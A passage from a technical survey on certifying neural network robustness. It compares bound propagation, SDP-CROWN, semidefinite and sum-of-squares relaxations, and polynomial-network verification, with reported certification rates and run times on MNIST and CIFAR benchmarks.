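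Mixed-integer solvers also have rounding problems, and the sign function makes them worse. Yang and colleagues give the example of a unit whose computed input is −1.95 × 10⁻¹⁴. Its output should be −1, but a rounding error could easily flip it to 1, which can change the feasibility of a solution and the final bound. They therefore required a margin of 10⁻⁷ before the solver could assign a sign. For the SDP, they note that interval arithmetic can enclose the errors and give a rigorous bound.

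The margin makes a mixed-integer run more reliable, but the run is still not a proof. A proof would need a repaired linear bound for each of the possibly millions of cases that the solver discarded, while an SDP has a single certificate to check. Even that certificate describes the network in exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed sign network also rounds and may flip the same unit.

### Linear bounds and case splitting

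Bound propagation is the main alternative to semidefinite relaxation. It encloses each ReLU between two linear functions and substitutes these backwards, layer by layer, until the margin has a linear upper bound in terms of the input. Maximizing that bound over a box takes one pass of arithmetic, which graphics processors do quickly. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues note in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) that such methods scale to networks with millions of neurons. When the bound is too loose, branch-and-bound splits ReLUs into active and inactive cases and bounds each separately.

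*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) improves this process by reusing its linear constraints. If a case assumes that a unit is inactive, that assumption implies a linear inequality on the input, which the method uses to shrink the input box or tighten the ranges of other units. The technique is part of α-β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition.

For L∞ changes of 0.3 on one MNIST network, the verifier certified 76% of images in 6.4 seconds each, and attacks put the upper limit for any method at 76.5%. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, with changes of 2/255, it certified 51.5% against a limit of 65%. On the competition's networks for TinyImageNet, a harder set of colour photographs, it verified 72% against a limit of 78.5%, in 10.5 seconds each. Both times are averages over the verified cases only.

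### Semidefinite bounds at the cost of linear ones

Bound propagation does much worse when the L2 norm limits the attacker. To bound the ReLUs, it encloses the n-dimensional ball of possible inputs in a box, whose corners are √n times farther from the centre than the ball's surface is. SDP-CROWN replaces the linear bound on a layer with one derived from a first-order SDP over the ball itself. The new bound has an explicit formula, so it doesn't need an SDP solver, and it adds one parameter per layer.

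The running network shows the difference when its inputs range over the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. Both v₁ and v₂ then lie between −√2 and √2, and the upper sides of the two triangles give F ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 2.414. But v₁² + v₂² is at most 2 on the disc, so |v₁| + |v₂| is also at most 2. Since ReLU(v) = (v + |v|)/2, F ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, and the bound of 2 is exact.

The largest network in Chiu and colleagues' 2025 tests of SDP-CROWN was a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. At an L2 radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 images, taking 73 seconds per image, and attacks showed that at most 72.5% could be certified. Plain bound propagation certified 2.5%, and adding case splitting raised this only to 5%. They had retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants, and multiplying the layers' constants alone certified 47.5%.

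A full first-order SDP was still tighter than SDP-CROWN where it could run. On a small MNIST network, the full SDP certified 53% of images, against an upper limit of 54%, but took about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% and took 2.5 seconds per image.

SDP-CROWN gives much weaker bounds on networks trained without a limit on the Lipschitz constant. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses this in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, which can be far too wide in some directions. The 2026 method by Chiu and colleagues keeps the tilted ellipsoid. Its bound then requires a large matrix of the form σI − A to be positive semidefinite, where A depends on the weights and the multipliers. The method enforces this without computing eigenvalues, by requiring σ to be at least each diagonal entry of A plus a weighted sum of the absolute values of the other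 entries in its row. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a graphics processor can check it quickly. It suits convolutional layers, where the large entries of A tend to be near the diagonal.

On five networks without Lipschitz regularization, the new method with case splitting certified a share of images 27 to 63.5 percentage points higher than earlier methods did. On a CIFAR-10 network at radius 32/255, where the upper limit was 63.5%, it certified 39.5% of images without splitting and 49% with it. SDP-CROWN certified 9%, and the best earlier method with splitting certified 13.5%.

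### First-order solvers and the gap to order 2

Boyer and colleagues use MOSEK to solve one first-order SDP per image, covering all the wrong classes together. They also remove units that are always active. This creates products between distant layers, which they replace with linear bounds to keep the blocks small, but the bounds loosen the relaxation.

The results are mixed. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 100 units, the method certified 25 of 96 correctly classified images at 5,896 seconds per image, while an older layer-by-layer SDP certified 41 at 559 seconds per image. With layers of 200 units, the method certified 71 of 100 images and the older SDP certified 56, but the method took 5,054 seconds per image and the older SDP took 906. The method's advantage is clearest with many classes. On a CIFAR-100 network, it took 2,091 seconds per image, while the older SDP took 72,136 seconds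 on the one image tested. The newer method certified 121 of the 139 correctly classified images, but the network had misclassified the other 861 of the 1,000 tested.

The table sets these results beside the second-order tests of Newton and Papachristodoulou.

| Method | Network | Allowed change | Certified | Limit from attacks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-and-Verify | CIFAR-10, convolutional | L∞, 2/255 | 51.5% | 65% | 7.7 s |
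| SDP-CROWN | CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons, small Lipschitz constant | L2, 8/255 | 63.5% | 72.5% | 73 s |
| Affine images with splitting | the same network | L2, 8/255 | 70.5% | 72.5% | 14 s |
| Affine images with splitting | CIFAR-10, no Lipschitz regularization | L2, 32/255 | 49% | 63.5% | 49 s |
| One first-order SDP | MNIST, nine layers of 200 | L∞, 0.015 | 71 of 100 | not reported | 5,054 s |
| Sparse second order | random weights, two inputs, five layers of 8 | box | near-exact output region | not applicable | 688 s |

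The largest network with a near-optimal second-order bound had 64 hidden units, about a thousandth the size of the 65,000-neuron classifier. HR-2 handled a 784–500 network, but applied order 2 only to pairs of variables.

Most rows of the table cannot be ranked directly. An L∞ limit of 2/255 on 3,072 inputs allows a total change of Euclidean length 111/255, but no single input can change by more than 2/255. An L2 limit of 32/255 allows one input to change by the full 32/255. Neither set of attacks contains the other, so the percentages for the two norms measure robustness to different attacks. Training also affects the percentages, since a small Lipschitz constant makes a network easier to verify. Hardware affects the running times. SDP-CROWN certified the same 63.5% on the large classifier in the 2026 tests, but in 38.5 seconds instead of 73. Boyer and colleagues used a 64-core processor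 rather than a graphics card, and they also count only correctly classified images.

### Splitting cases or raising the order

For the running network on its original box, splitting on the signs of v₁ and v₂ gives three linear problems that prove the exact bound of 2, a bound that no finite order of the hierarchy attains in the ordinary ReLU encoding. If v₁ ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the triangle relaxation bounds the second unit's output by v₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2. If v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≤ 0, then F = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. If both are at least 0, then F = 2x₁ ≤ 2. With enough splits, branch-and-bound settles every ReLU problem.

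The argument for higher-order relaxations is that they grow more slowly than a complete search as the number of undecided units increases. With 40 undecided units, a complete search has about 10¹² cases, while a full second-order relaxation in 40 variables still fits on a large server. Good bounds usually, but not always, let the search discard most cases early. To verify the stability of one drone controller, Clip-and-Verify needed 1.1 billion subproblems and 22 hours, and the same verifier without clipping had not finished after three days. However, order 2 could outperform complete search only in a narrow range of problem sizes, because without sparsity it is impractical at 100 variables.

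Recent results support combining tighter bounds with splitting. On one MNIST network under L2 changes, linear bounds with splitting certified 29.5% of images, while the affine-image bound certified 69% alone and 86.5% with splitting. Under L∞ changes, linear bounds with splitting sometimes come within a percentage point of the limit, so a tighter relaxation can add little in those cases. Boyer and colleagues suggest using their SDP inside a branch-and-bound search, where each split makes more units stable and shrinks the SDP. None of these comparisons includes a second-order relaxation.

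### Polynomial activations

If a network's activation functions are polynomials, its scores are polynomials in the input, and one can look for the exact distance to the nearest misclassified point. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, do this for the L2 norm. Let ξ be the input and B(x) the score of its class minus that of another class. The nearest point on the boundary B = 0, if the boundary is smooth there, satisfies

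x − ξ + λ∇B(x) = 0,  B(x) = 0,

which is a system of n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns. The method finds all its complex solutions, keeps the real ones and takes the smallest distance. It repeats this for each wrong class. One can ignore the scores of the remaining classes, because on the way to any point of B = 0 the prediction must already have changed or be about to change.

Homotopy continuation finds the solutions by starting from a system with known solutions, gradually deforming it into the target system, and following each solution along the way. For example, the three cube roots of 1 solve x³ − 1 = 0. Deforming this equation into x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0 carries them to the real root 2 and the non-real roots 1 ± √3i.

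The number of paths to follow depends on the Euclidean distance degree, which counts the complex solutions for a generic input. For one hidden layer of h units with activation tᵏ and generic weights, Alexandr and colleagues prove that it equals

k·(1 + (k − 1) + … + (k − 1)^(r−1)), where r = min(n, h).

For a 784–500 network, the number of solutions is only 1,000 with squared activations but about 10¹⁵¹ with cubic ones. Special structure can lower the number: a simplified attention layer with ten input variables had at most 1,155 solutions, compared with 3,069 for a generic cubic. These models are still very small, and scaling the method to larger ones remains an open problem.

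The moment hierarchy is a natural competitor to other verifiers for networks with polynomial activations. With squared activations and one hidden layer, the margin is a quadratic function of the input. An L2 ball is a single quadratic constraint, so the first-order relaxation is exact by the S-lemma. Margins of higher degree need higher-order relaxations, which are not guaranteed to be exact.

If a numerical error makes path tracking lose the solution nearest to ξ, the method reports too large a safe radius. Alexandr and colleagues note that tracking unnecessary paths can cause such losses when counting solutions. An approximate sum-of-squares certificate, by contrast, can be checked and repaired afterwards.

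### Sum-of-squares programs inside a network

Sum-of-squares programs can also serve as a component of a network. In *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026), a network predicts the coefficients of a polynomial problem, and a layer solves its sparse relaxation and returns the certified bound. Training requires the derivative of that bound with respect to each coefficient. When the optimal solution is unique, this derivative is the optimal pseudo-moment of the corresponding monomial. For example, if b is the coefficient of x₁x₂ in the objective, the derivative of the bound with respect to b is the optimal pseudo-moment P[x₁x₂].

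Gursoy and Mansard read these pseudo-moments directly from the clique blocks, without building a dense matrix. In controlled tests, a complete call, including the solve, ran 1.6 to 2.7 times faster than with a general-purpose differentiation method on the same sparse relaxation. On a relatively large problem, the layer used 1.7 GiB of memory, compared with 160 GiB for a dense version. The certificate covers the polynomial problem whose coefficients the network has just predicted. It does not verify the network, because a different input can produce different coefficients, and the certificate does not limit them.
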